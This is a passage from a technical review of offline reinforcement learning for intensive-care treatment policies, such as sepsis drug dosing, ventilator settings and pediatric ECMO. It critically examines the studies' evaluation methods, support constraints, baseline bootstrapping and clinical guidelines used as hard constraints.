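In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Neural Network for Dynamic Treatment Recommendation* (2018), Wang, He and colleagues used the weighted sum to recommend lists of drugs. They divided 22,865 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III into 24-hour steps and let the policy choose among 1,000 medications. The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death. An actor network proposed the drugs, a critic network estimated their value, and a recurrent network summarized the patient's history.

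They measured agreement with clinicians by the number of drugs on both lists divided by the number on either.

| Method | Estimated mortality | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.1% | 0.376 |
| Reward only | 21.2% | 0.064 |
| Both | 15.7% | 0.409 |

The agreement scores are more informative. A policy trained on reward alone had almost no overlap with clinicians' prescriptions, which is a good reason not to use such a policy. Oddly, the combined method matched clinicians better than pure imitation did, but the models also differed in design. Results were best with ε at 0.5 and 0.6.

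The mortality estimates are much weaker evidence. Wang's team grouped test patients' Q-values into narrow bands, calculated the death rate in each band, and looked up the rate that matched each policy's average Q-value. All of these patients had received their clinicians' treatment, and those with high Q-values died less often partly because they were already healthier. The method therefore gives a policy with inflated Q-values the low death rate of healthier patients. In the small example, giving everyone the second drug would have an average Q-value of 1.00 and an estimated mortality close to zero.

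*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, also from 2018, has no penalty for departing from clinician behavior. It starts from a cloned policy and relies only on small training updates to stay near it, but many small updates could still add up to a large departure. A neural network trained on 17,898 patients predicts how a patient's state will change over four hours. The policy trains on simulated stays of ten time steps and is updated after each batch. The simulated patients became less realistic as the stays grew longer.

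The average return in the records was 9.90. Two estimators gave values of 10.8 and 11.5 for the new policy, and 12.1 and 12.8 for a mixture that used the clinician policy for the mildest and most severe cases and the new policy for those in between. A third estimator's values were all between 9.33 and 9.36, too close to distinguish the policies. The mixture makes clinical sense if clinicians follow effective protocols at both extremes, but the simulator was also less accurate there, and the results don't show which of these explains the mixture's higher estimates.

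Yu, Ren and Dong (2020), in *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied Wang's weighted sum to 8,860 intensive care admissions. Every ten minutes, the policy chose whether to keep the patient on a ventilator and which of four levels of the sedative propofol to give. The reward increased with stable vital signs and successful removal of the ventilator, and decreased with each hour on it. The policy took 20 rounds of training to reach 99% agreement with clinicians on ventilation with the imitation term, and 60 without it.

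This shows faster training, but 99% agreement on ventilation is easy to reach. The input included whether the patient was already on the ventilator, and the study excluded patients ventilated for less than a day, which is 144 ten-minute steps. If the ventilator comes off once in that time, a rule that repeats the last decision is right more than 99% of the time. Sedation is a better test. Both versions agreed with clinicians on it only 41.5% of the time, although the version with imitation made smaller errors (a mean squared error of 2.49 against 3.10). The study did not estimate patient outcomes. A policy trained to agree with clinicians should agree with them more, so these results don't show that it treats patients better.

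In *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) changed the equation for Q-values for patients with a SOFA score below 5. They replaced the highest Q-value in the next state with the Q-value of the treatment the clinician actually gave next. If the state in the small example came next in a mildly ill patient's stay, the usual method would pass back 1.00 from the second drug, while Wu's method would pass back 0.735 on average. This stops an overestimate from spreading to earlier decisions, but the policy can still choose the overrated drug when the patient reaches that state.

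On MIMIC-III sepsis patients, the team estimated survival at 97.81% for this policy, 97.49% for the same method without the clinician's treatment in the equation, and 83.26% for clinicians. On 1,500 patients from other hospitals, the estimates with and without the clinician's treatment were 95.83% and 94.62%. Including it therefore raised estimated survival by only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Removing eight of the 45 input variables had a much larger effect, raising the estimate for a standard method from 89.35% to 96.48%.

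A survival rate of 97.81% would mean preventing almost nine in ten of the deaths, which is not believable for a change in the doses of two treatments that patients already receive. Wu's team converted expected returns into survival rates with a lookup that is much like Wang's and has the same weakness. RL-DITR, an insulin-dosing system that also combines imitation with reward, was later tested in patients.

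### Penalties that vary with the patient

More recent systems are designed to penalize the policy most where the records are least informative. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapted conservative Q-learning to choose five ventilator settings, which have 13,440 possible combinations. They used records from 11,585 patients, divided into two-hour steps. A transformer neural network processes the patient's recent history. The reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, with smaller intermediate rewards for improvements in a severity score and in driving pressure, a measure of strain on the lungs.

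The penalty weight is α₀ × exp(β × u), where u is the model's uncertainty about the patient. The model calculates u from how much one of its internal outputs varies across the steps of the patient's history. This uncertainty may well be high for a patient whose condition is changing quickly, but its calculation doesn't include the number of similar patients in the records.

The team tested the policies with fitted Q-evaluation, which uses the records to train a second model that estimates a policy's value. They also ran each policy on 98 digital twins, which are simulated patients based on a model of the heart and lungs and calibrated with data from a German hospital. A policy met the safety targets if it kept oxygen, carbon dioxide and peak airway pressure within set limits.

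| Policy | Value from the records | Safety targets met on digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| Standard conservative Q-learning | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| Transformer with varying penalty | 0.87 | 48.0% |

Standard conservative Q-learning looked far better than clinicians when tested on the records but did clearly worse than them on the twins. Anyone relying on the records alone would have chosen it over current care, even though it met the safety targets less often. The new method did best on both tests, but its lead over clinicians on the twins is equivalent to only four patients out of 98. It also reduced driving pressure in 44.9% of cases, against 37.8% for clinicians, but this partly reflects its training, since driving pressure was included in its reward.

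*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) replaces the count of similar patients with a distance. For each recorded combination of state and treatment, the method finds the ten closest combinations in the data and averages their distances from it. The 30% of records with the closest neighbors receive no penalty. For the rest, the method subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows with the average distance. It calculates all the penalties before training, so they add almost nothing to the running time.

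A treatment given to 400 patients would have many more close neighbors than one given to four, so this penalty can distinguish the two versions of the small example. Wanjari proves that a large enough distance penalty keeps estimates below the true values if similar treatments in similar patients have similar effects. The proof requires knowing how quickly the effects can change, which nobody knows for sepsis. The working version also departs from the proof by not penalizing the closest 30%.

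Wanjari added the penalty to implicit Q-learning, a method that learns only from recorded treatments, and trained both versions on MIMIC-III sepsis data with the usual 25 doses. With the penalty, agreement with clinicians fell from 68.7% to 64.2% overall but rose from 75.0% to 86.4% in the last few steps of a stay. By each model's own Q-values, the policy's choices were slightly worse than the clinicians' without the penalty (−0.017) and slightly better with it (+0.014).

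Wanjari interprets this as an improvement that preserves safety. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a model's own Q-values cannot show that its choices are better, and the study has no separate estimate of outcomes. High agreement at the end of a stay is also ambiguous, since some of those final decisions may have been comfort care.

### When learning from outcomes can beat cloning

All of these designs assume that outcomes can teach a policy something that imitation cannot. In their 2022 paper, Kumar and colleagues worked out when this is true for the same amount of data. They compared how far each method can fall short of the best possible policy. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the data terms, the limits are:

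cloning: (C* − 1) × H/2 + S × H/N

conservative offline reinforcement learning: √(C* × S × H/N) + C* × S × H/N

S is the number of states, N the number of recorded steps and H the effective number of decisions in a stay. C* measures how well the records cover the best policy. For each combination of state and treatment, divide how often that policy would use it by how often it occurs in the records; C* is the largest of these ratios. In the small example, C* is 1/0.40 = 2.5 if a slight increase is the best choice and 1/0.02 = 50 if the second drug is best.

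The first term for cloning doesn't contain N, so if clinicians fall short of the best policy, more records of the same kind won't close that gap. Both terms for reinforcement learning shrink as N grows, but a large C* makes them shrink slowly. With 200 patients and one decision, the limit is about 0.12 if the slight increase is best. If the second drug is best, the limit is about 0.75, which guarantees very little on a scale from 0 to 1.

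When the demonstrations are perfect, C* is 1 and no method can improve on cloning in the worst case. Reinforcement learning can do better with near-perfect demonstrations if only a few decisions are critical and most others allow several good choices. It can also gain from imperfect demonstrations if the mistakes in them cover enough alternatives. In that case, its shortfall grows with √H, while cloning's grows with H.

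Experiments with simulated robots strongly supported the last point. On three grasping tasks, cloning expert demonstrations succeeded 15% to 33% of the time, while conservative Q-learning trained on an equal amount of noisier data succeeded 86% to 92% of the time. The results were less clear with human demonstrations, which are closer to hospital records. On four tasks for a robotic hand, conservative Q-learning without careful tuning scored lower than cloning on three, and both scored zero on the fourth. After tuning, it scored higher than cloning on two tasks (78% against 71% and 74% against 73%) and lower on a third (79% against 86%).

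### Whether hospital records meet the conditions

Hospital treatment meets some of the conditions. The analysis assumes that the total reward for a stay has a fixed limit, which is true when survival earns 1 and death 0. Hospital stays also involve many decisions, though 18 four-hour steps is short compared with the 27,000 steps in some of the video games that Kumar's team tested. Clinicians are not perfect, so a learned policy should have room to improve on their decisions.

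Coverage is more doubtful. Nobody can calculate C* from the records, because the best policy is unknown. It is probably small where clinicians disagree about common treatments, such as whether to keep a vasopressor dose steady or raise it slightly, but it is large or infinite where the best treatment is one they rarely or never give.

The variation in hospital records also differs from the noise that helped the robots. A noisy robot program makes mistakes at random, so its good and bad choices occur in comparable situations, but clinicians vary their treatment for reasons. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of systems that simulate patients, lists physician behavior, institutional practice and the selection of patients for treatment as confounders in such data. If clinicians give the second drug only to patients who look strong enough to tolerate it, and the record doesn't show this,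 the drug's estimated value will be too high however many patients receive it. The theory's guarantees don't cover this case because they assume that the state contains everything relevant. The penalties don't fix the problem either, because they correct for rare treatments but not for biased comparisons between common ones.

The condition about critical decisions is plausible for stable patients, who can probably tolerate a range of doses. But the formal version allows only roughly one critical four-hour step in a 72-hour stay, and it must hold under any policy, including a bad one. A policy that withholds vasopressors could put a patient in a critical state for much longer than four hours. The proof also assumes that the records contain enough examples of every treatment in every state, which hospital records never do.

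According to the theory, reinforcement learning should have an advantage when a policy moves to a new hospital, because patients there arrive in different conditions from those in the training data. This assumes that treatments work the same way in both hospitals. The new hospital may also measure patients differently, stock different drugs or have fewer nurses to adjust doses.

Tuning is difficult in practice even where the conditions hold. Kumar's team tuned their methods without new trials, but they could then run the finished policies in a simulator to see which worked. Researchers who tune α on hospital records can usually check their choice only against another estimate from the same records.

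## Restricting the policy to treatments the data support

A large enough estimated gain can outweigh a penalty. Some designs instead set limits that apply whatever a treatment's estimated value, either barring weakly supported treatments or keeping their use close to the rate at which clinicians used them.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) introduced batch-constrained Q-learning for continuous actions, such as a robot's movements. The method is meant to prevent extrapolation error, the false values that a network can give to actions missing from its data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) simplified the method for a fixed list of actions, which suits a grid of doses.

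A behavior-cloning model first estimates how often clinicians chose each treatment in a given state. The method divides each of these probabilities by that of the most common treatment and keeps a treatment only if

μ(a | s) / (highest μ in state s) > τ

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The policy then chooses the remaining treatment with the highest Q-value. The same restriction applies during training, when the equation for Q-values looks up the highest value in the next state, so a barred treatment cannot inflate the values of earlier decisions.

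In the small example, the ratios are 1 for holding the dose, 0.80 for a slight increase, 0.16 for a sharp increase and 0.04 for the second drug. A threshold of 0.3 allows only the first two, and the policy chooses the slight increase, which has an estimated survival of 0.75. A threshold of 0.1 also allows the sharp increase, which the policy then chooses because its estimated survival is 0.8125. A threshold below 0.04 allows all four treatments, so the policy again chooses whichever has the highest estimated survival.

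The ratio measures how far clinicians agree, not how much evidence the records contain about a treatment. If clinicians had held the dose for 90% of patients, no alternative could pass a threshold of 0.3, however many patients had received it. As with the penalties, enlarging the records to 20,000 patients in the same proportions would make no difference, because the second drug's ratio would still be 0.04.

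Fujimoto and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games, using 10 million moves by a partly trained program that sometimes moved at random. The other offline methods generally failed to beat that program. Batch-constrained Q-learning matched or beat the program's play with the random moves removed, and Fujimoto and colleagues liken it to a robust form of imitation. As in the robot experiments, the mistakes were random, which probably made them easier to filter out than clinicians' deliberate choices. The method did slightly worse than clinicians on the digital twins in the ventilator study by Yu, Liu and colleagues.

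*Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) combines the same threshold with a model that allows uneven intervals between decisions.

### Baseline bootstrapping

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, judge support by the number of records instead. The baseline is the policy that produced the data, which in a hospital is the clinician policy. Their method has four steps:

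1. Count how often each treatment occurs in each state, and mark every treatment that falls below a minimum count.
2. Give each marked treatment the same probability that clinicians gave it.
3. Add up the clinicians' probabilities for the unmarked treatments, and give the whole total to the one with the highest Q-value.
4. Recalculate the Q-values under the new policy, and repeat until it stops changing.

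With a minimum of 10 patients, only the second drug is marked, so it keeps its 2% of patients and the other 98% get the sharp increase. Estimated survival is 0.98 × 0.8125 + 0.02 × 1.00 = 0.816, and the method passes this value back to the previous decision in a stay. A minimum of 20 marks the sharp increase as well, so 90% of patients get a slight increase and estimated survival is 0.76. With a minimum of 100, only holding the dose qualifies, and the policy is identical to the clinicians'.

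This rule does respond to evidence. With 20,000 patients, the second drug would have 400 recipients, enough to meet any of these minimums, and the policy would give it to everyone.

Leaving a drug at 2% does not quite reproduce what clinicians did, because the policy picks patients at random among those whose records look alike, while clinicians had reasons for their choices. If those reasons are missing from the record, the drug may do worse for the policy's patients than it did for the clinicians' patients.

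The rule also leaves a rare treatment's probability unchanged whatever the treatment's estimated value, as *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) points out. The policy would still give the second drug to 2% of patients even if three of the four patients who received it had died. Laroche and colleagues therefore tried a variant that may lower a rare treatment's probability but never raise it. Their safety proof does not apply to the variant, but in their simulations it was safer than the original, judged by the worst 1% of runs, and it usually performed better on average too.

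### How many patients are enough

The proof for the original method gives a limit ζ on how much worse than the baseline the new policy can be, with high probability. *More for Less* (2023) rearranges the result to give the minimum count it requires:

N = 32 × V² × log(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ) / (ζ² × (1 − γ)²)

V is the largest possible return, S the number of states, A the number of treatments and δ the accepted chance of failure. The small example has one state, four treatments and a single decision, so the discount factor γ is 0. It requires about 18,500 patients per treatment to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that survival falls no more than 10 percentage points below the clinicians' rate. With the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 treatments, and a γ of 0.99, the same guarantee requires about 17 billion.

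The formula covers the worst case and does not account for the estimated improvement, so a much smaller count may be enough in practice. But no proof supports a minimum of 10, and Laroche and colleagues treat the number as a setting to tune.

The small example shows how arbitrary a minimum of 10 can be. Of the 16 patients whose dose clinicians raised sharply, 13 survived. If the true survival rate were 0.70, there would still be about a 25% chance of at least 13 surviving. Luck could explain about equally well why every patient given the second drug survived, yet the rule leaves that drug at 2% of patients and gives the sharp increase to the other 98%. If both true rates were 0.70, the policy's survival rate would be 0.70, against 0.72 for the clinicians.

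The original proof also assumes that the baseline's probabilities are known exactly, but a hospital can only estimate them from data. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar bounds for a baseline estimated this way.

### Drawing several options and choosing the best

In a proposal-then-selection design, an imitation model samples N treatments according to the estimated probability that clinicians would choose each one, and a value model picks the one with the highest estimated value. A treatment that clinicians rarely use can be picked only if it is among the N sampled.

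The policy's exact probabilities are easy to calculate. Rank the treatments by estimated value. Let F(a) be the clinicians' total probability for treatment a and everything ranked below it, and G(a) the total for everything ranked below it. Then

probability of choosing a = F(a)^N − G(a)^N

With four draws, the policy chooses the second drug if it appears at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. It chooses the sharp increase if that appears and the second drug doesn't, which has probability 0.98⁴ − 0.90⁴, or 26.6%. It chooses the slight increase with probability 59% and holds the dose with probability 6%.

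With N draws, no treatment's probability can rise more than N-fold, so the number of draws limits how far the policy can depart from clinicians' choices. With 100 draws, 87% of patients would get the second drug.

The table compares the designs on the same 200 patients. The last column uses an assumed true survival rate of 0.70 for the second drug and the same estimates as before for everything else. Under that assumption, the clinicians' own survival rate would be 0.729.

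| Design | Slight increase | Sharp increase | Second drug | Predicted survival | Survival if the drug's true rate is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative threshold 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Relative threshold 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.813 | 0.813 |
| Minimum of 20 patients | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.760 | 0.754 |
| Minimum of 10 patients | 0% | 98% | 2% | 0.816 | 0.810 |
| Best of 4 draws | 59% | 27% | 8% | 0.783 | 0.760 |
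| Best of 8 draws | 43% | 42% | 15% | 0.813 | 0.769 |

Best-of-N selection loses most when the drug is overrated, because it lets the drug's share grow. But it gives the sharp increase to fewer patients than the two designs that give it to 98% or more.

### Minimum counts for children on ECMO

Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, applied baseline bootstrapping to data from 78 children on ECMO, which oxygenates blood outside the body. Pediatric ECMO data are scarce. The international registry recorded only 2,394 runs in 2021, and testing new strategies on these children would be unethical.

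The records cover more than 6,000 hours. Every hour, the policy chooses whether to raise, lower or keep each of four settings: the machine's blood flow, its oxygen flow, the oxygen concentration of its gas, and the ventilator's oxygen concentration. The reward rises when measurements such as blood pressure and lactate move toward target ranges that physicians chose. It falls by 5 points at a first abnormal assessment for brain injury and by 5 to 10 points for new or persistent injury afterwards. It rises by 5 points if the child recovers.

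The team sorted the hours into 100 clusters of similar states and counted clinicians' choices in each. They compared policies restricted by minimum counts of 5, 10 and 15 with an imitation model and with a policy that maximized reward without restriction. They estimated each policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation. Disagreement is the share of decisions in which the policy's most likely choice differed from the clinician's.

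| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement | Balance Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | −0.18 | 68% | 0.47 |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 6% | 0.50 |
| Minimum count of 5 | −3.04 | 20% | 0.65 |
| Minimum count of 10 | −3.56 | 11% | 0.63 |
| Minimum count of 15 | −3.56 | 9% | 0.63 |

With a minimum of 5, the policy scored 1.28 points above imitation, which is about a quarter of the penalty for a first abnormal brain assessment. It disagreed with clinicians 71% less often than the unrestricted policy did, but this comparison is a weak test, since choosing among three options at random would disagree with them about 67% of the time. The study gives no estimated value for the clinicians, so it doesn't show whether the policy would improve on their care.

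The Balance Score rescales estimated value and agreement to run from 0 to 1, then takes their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. Each scale runs from the worst to the best result across all combinations of policy, machine setting and split of the data, so adding one very bad policy could change every score. If the scales were set from the averages in the table instead, imitation and the unrestricted policy would both score 0, and the minimum counts of 5 and 10 would score 0.44 and 0.31 instead of 0.65 and 0.63. The reported 38% improvement over the unrestricted policy therefore depends partly on how the scales were set. The score also treats agreement as a measure of safety, although a policy can agree with clinicians 94% of the time and be dangerous in the remaining 6%.

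The counts are less reassuring than they look because they are counts of hours, and five hours in one cluster could all come from the same child. Training on two thirds of the records leaves roughly 42 hours per cluster, and clinicians changed nothing in most of those hours.

Another problem is that the team kept only the first 48 hours of records for children whose brain assessments stayed normal, but kept everything up to the last assessment for children with persistent or worsening injury. Later hours therefore include none of the children who stayed well throughout, and treatments typical of those hours may look harmful for that reason alone.

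The disagreement may also be low because the model's input contained the clinician's action. The state includes each machine setting's change since the previous hour, and the team defined the action from the same kind of change, so a model could copy the action from its input unless the team offset the two in time.

Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues say that neither of their measures establishes benefit or safety, and call for validation at other hospitals and review by clinicians.

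### A language model that proposes sepsis doses

Pei and colleagues used best-of-N selection in their sepsis system, R-LLMC. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on clinicians' choices for 4,043 MIMIC-III patients. The model takes a patient's measurements as labeled text and assigns a probability to each of the 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid doses. The system draws eight combinations, and a separate numerical model, the critic, ranks them by estimated long-term outcome.

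The critic produces two value estimates for each dose. The system sets a dose aside if its two estimates differ too much, unless this happens for all eight doses. Pei's team warn that a dose can be likely under the language model and still have little support in the records.

On 500 other patients, the policy's estimated value was 0.881 and the clinicians' was 0.667, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. The difference was 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). These are doubly robust estimates, which combine predicted values with reweighted records. Fitted Q-evaluation gave a smaller difference, with values of 0.685 for the policy and 0.567 for the clinicians.

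The larger estimate is hard to believe. Later rewards count for slightly less, so even if everyone survived a stay of average length, the value would be only about 0.92. A value of 0.881 would mean that about 2% of patients died, whereas 15.2% actually did.

Such a number can arise because the estimate depends on very few patients. In the study's diagnostics, the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and a single patient carried two thirds of the total weight. The same estimator gave the language model a value of −0.108 when it imitated clinicians without the critic. That value implies that more than half of the patients would die under the imitated care, although 85% survived the actual care. Without the disagreement rule, best-of-8 selection scored 1.022, above the maximum possible value. The confidence interval treats the fitted models as fixed, so it leaves out any error in them.

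The comparisons between versions are more useful. Pei and colleagues replaced the language model with a small numerical network trained on the same choices. Both scored 0.583 on fitted Q-evaluation before selection. After selection, the network scored 0.711 and the language model 0.685, so the gain came from the critic and the selection. The language model's advantage is that clinicians can read its inputs and outputs.

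The team also let the critic choose freely among all 25 doses. The estimated value, 0.684, was almost the same as with the language model's proposals, but the free critic departed so far from clinicians' recorded choices that the team had to cap 92% of the weighting ratios, against 47% with the proposals. Drawing proposals from an imitation model kept the policy closer to care that the records can be used to evaluate, but didn't raise the estimated value.

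The second-site test used 571 intensive care patients at Peking University Third Hospital, where mortality was 34%. The researchers left the language model unchanged, refitted the critic and the evaluation models on local data, and limited the policy's choices to five vasopressor levels. The estimated difference from clinicians was +0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the policy may be no better than current care.

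Even that result is weak evidence about the policy's own choices, because the team blended every tested policy with the local clinicians' behavior to keep the weights stable. After blending, a policy of random doses had an estimated value of 0.330, the same as the clinicians', so the evaluation is unlikely to detect a modest improvement.

### Keeping the whole course of treatment near the data

A policy can choose a common treatment at every step and still bring a patient to a state that the records do not cover. For example, one more liter of fluid may be an ordinary choice for a patient with low urine output, but a policy that makes this choice ten times in a row may produce a fluid load that no recorded patient had. Its estimates for the next decision would then be guesses.

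*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies its limit to the whole course of treatment. Its method, OGSRL, first learns which combinations of state and treatment lie in well-populated parts of the data. It then trains a policy on simulated patients and counts the steps that fall outside this region. The policy must maximize reward while keeping the average count per patient below a set limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a few patients may still leave the region.

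The team used 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. The policy set continuous doses of fluid and vasopressor, and its reward rose as the SOFA score fell. It also had to satisfy limits on oxygen saturation and urine output. To simulate a patient's next state, the team looked up what had happened to similar patients in the records.

In this simulator, the restriction raised the trained policies' agreement with clinicians' doses from close to zero to 55%. It also kept simulated patients in conditions resembling the recorded ones, whereas without it the simulated courses were too unstable for mortality to be estimated. Adding the same restriction to conservative Q-learning raised agreement from 79% to 91%, but estimated mortality rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.5%.

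The reported 78% reduction in mortality is a fall from 6.32% under standard care to 1.38% under the new policy. It is not a reliable forecast for real patients, because the team calculated the 1.38% by running the policy on simulated patients from the same kind of nearest-neighbor model that had trained it. If the model wrongly predicts that patients recover after a certain dose, the policy learns to give that dose, and the evaluation then counts the simulated recoveries as successes. The low mortality under standard care is another reason for caution. Mortality was 15.2% among Pei's MIMIC-III patients, and the simulation counts only deaths within about three days.

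The choice of state variables is a more basic weakness. The team kept variables that correlated with the SOFA score, and the 13 they kept include neither blood pressure nor lactate. Clinicians raise a vasopressor dose mainly because blood pressure is low. A model without blood pressure cannot distinguish patients who needed the drug from those who didn't, so its predictions about vasopressors are confounded even where data are plentiful.

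OGSRL also has a proof that its estimates are close to the truth inside the well-populated region. The limit on the error depends on the number of records multiplied by h^(2n+m), where h is a smoothing width, n the number of state variables and m the number of treatments. With 13 state variables and 2 treatments, the exponent is 28. For a million records and a width of 0.5, the product is about 0.004, which is too small for the limit to guarantee anything. The proof also assumes a different method of finding the region from the one used in the experiments.

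### Guarded Q-learning in simulated patients

A fairer test uses simulated patients, because their responses to any treatment are known. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built such a test from MIMIC-III. They fitted a separate model to each of 110 sepsis patients, combining simple physiological equations with a neural network, and kept ten of these patients for testing. Each simulated stay lasted 96 hours and included 20 treatment decisions.

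A program trained on each simulated patient stood in for the clinician. The team recorded its treatments, with small random changes, and used the recordings to train ordinary Q-learning, conservative Q-learning and a guarded version of conservative Q-learning. The guard lowers the value of any combination of state and treatment far from the center of the data, which discourages poorly supported combinations without ruling them out.

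The table gives the average SOFA score at the end of the stay, where lower is better. The program that generated the data scored 5.16.

| Training data | Q-learning | Conservative | Guarded conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test patient's own records | 7.81 | 6.55 | 5.82 |
| Ten similar patients | 7.74 | 7.57 | 7.00 |
| 100 other patients | 9.34 | 6.98 | 7.06 |

The guard clearly helped when a policy trained and ran on the same simulated patient. It made almost no difference when the policy trained on 100 patients and then treated a new one, which is how a hospital would use it. In a second experiment, with 15 test patients and a smaller training group, guarded policies did slightly better on new patients (8.87 against 9.08). With so few patients, these small differences don't mean much.

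In both experiments, every offline policy performed worse than the program that produced its data. That program was trained on the same patient it treated, so it probably left less room for improvement than real clinicians do. In a separate set of simulated patients with low blood pressure, the guarded policy kept pressure at or above 65 mmHg 86% of the time, compared with 78% for the same kind of program, though results varied widely between patients.

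The guarded policies stayed closest to the recorded treatments, followed by conservative and then ordinary Q-learning. But distance from a single center is a crude measure of how well the data support a treatment. If clinicians give high doses to one group and low doses to another, the center lies between them, at a dose nobody received, and that dose counts as the safest under the guard. Wang and colleagues describe MedGym as a stress test and caution against assuming its results will apply to real patients.

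### The treatments a restricted policy cannot find

Even if the second drug really does save 95% of patients, a policy with a relative threshold of 0.1 would give everyone the sharp increase instead. About 14 more patients in every 100 would then die, if the estimate for the sharp increase is right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states more generally that batch-constrained Q-learning cannot discover the best action in a state if the recorded decision-makers never take it there, however large the data set.

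A minimum count, by contrast, can allow an excluded treatment later, as more records accumulate. If clinicians keep giving the drug to 2% of patients, 10 people will have received it after about 500 patients and 100 after about 5,000. A treatment that clinicians never use stays excluded under either rule. Pooling records from several hospitals can help when a treatment is rare at one hospital but routine at another, provided that the patients are comparable.

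Best-of-4 selection would give the drug to nearly four times as many patients as clinicians do, so using it would produce evidence about the drug faster. But that would be an experiment on patients without the consent and monitoring of a trial. Yan and colleagues accept that their restriction may prevent the discovery of new treatment strategies.

These restrictions also leave every common treatment available, including common mistakes. If clinicians routinely give too much fluid in some state, the restrictions allow that dose because it appears often in the data, and the policy will avoid it only if its estimated value is lower than that of another allowed dose.

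## Clinical guidelines as hard constraints

Researchers can rule out even a common mistake by turning a written guideline into a hard constraint, which removes a treatment from the options regardless of its estimated value.

Suppose a guideline advises against sharp increases in vasopressor dose. In the small example, a relative threshold of 0.1 excludes the second drug, and the policy chooses the sharp increase, with an estimated survival of 0.8125. With the guideline added, it chooses the slight increase, with an estimated survival of 0.75. The guideline seems to reduce survival by 6.25 percentage points, but that estimate depends on the 16 patients who received a sharp increase. If one more of them had died, the two survival estimates would be equal. The 95% confidence interval for the guideline's effect on survival runs from a loss of about 28 points to a gain of about 15.

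The policy still needs the support threshold because the guideline doesn't cover the second drug. A policy that maximized survival under the guideline alone would give that drug to everyone.

### From a recommendation to a rule

Mechanical ventilators keep patients alive but can injure their lungs. Lung-protective ventilation reduces this injury, mainly by giving smaller breaths. In *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care* (2024), den Hengst, Otten and colleagues built a guideline for lung-protective ventilation into a treatment policy. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Behave* (den Hengst, 2023), describes the work in more detail. The guideline comes from a trial in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs, in which smaller breaths markedly reduced deaths in hospital.

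To write such a rule, researchers first choose variables that a computer can read. Here the variables are three ventilator settings: tidal volume (the size of each breath in milliliters per kilogram of ideal body weight), oxygen concentration, and positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), which keeps the lungs from collapsing between breaths. Researchers then set thresholds. The guideline starts patients at 6 ml/kg and lists suitable PEEP settings for each oxygen concentration. Den Hengst's team consulted clinicians and relaxed some of these limits because the guideline's settings are recommendations. Their rule allows an action if the tidal volume is at most 8.5 ml/kg and the oxygen and PEEP settings fall within any one of several listed ranges.

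Some recommendations can't become limits on treatment. The guideline's target for blood oxygen saturation is at least 88%, for example, but clinicians can't set a patient's saturation directly, and it may already be too low when ventilation starts. The team instead added four such targets to the reward.

Other rules apply only to certain patients. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) includes four such rules for type 2 diabetes. A policy may not start metformin if a standard measure of kidney function is below 30, or an SGLT2 inhibitor if it is below 45. It may not start a GLP-1 drug in a patient with pancreatitis, or a sulphonylurea in a patient over 70. The rules do not restrict raising the dose of a patient's current drugs, which is a separate action, so a policy could raise the metformin dose of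 a patient whose kidney function has dropped below 30.

Checking a guideline by computer also requires a way to handle missing measurements. Nambiar's team accepted kidney readings up to a year old. In the ventilator records, den Hengst's team carried each value forward for up to eight hours, but about 25% of tidal volumes were still missing. They filled these gaps using the five most similar records, so the clinicians' measured compliance depends partly on estimated settings.

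Dividing the settings into bins can change a rule again. Den Hengst's team used seven bins for each of the three settings, which gives 343 possible actions, and the rule allowed 72 of them. The thesis charts the choices of a policy that always followed the rule. That policy used four tidal volume bins and 18 combinations of oxygen and PEEP, which account for all 72 allowed actions. The table compares the allowed actions with the guideline and the written rule.

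| Setting | Guideline | Written rule | Range the filter allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume (ml/kg) | 6 to start | Up to 8.5 | Below 10 |
| PEEP at 50% oxygen (cmH₂O) | 8 or 10 | 4 to 10 | 7 to 11 |
| PEEP at 100% oxygen (cmH₂O) | 18 to 24 | 18 to 24 | 7 to 11 |

The last row is the most worrying because patients who need pure oxygen are among the sickest. The highest oxygen bin starts at 55%, so the filter treated a patient on pure oxygen like one on 55% and barred the PEEP settings that the guideline recommends for them. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions*, warn that dividing ventilator settings into bins limits the available actions and can compromise safety. Their system handles continuous and discrete settings together.

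### Filtering after learning or during it

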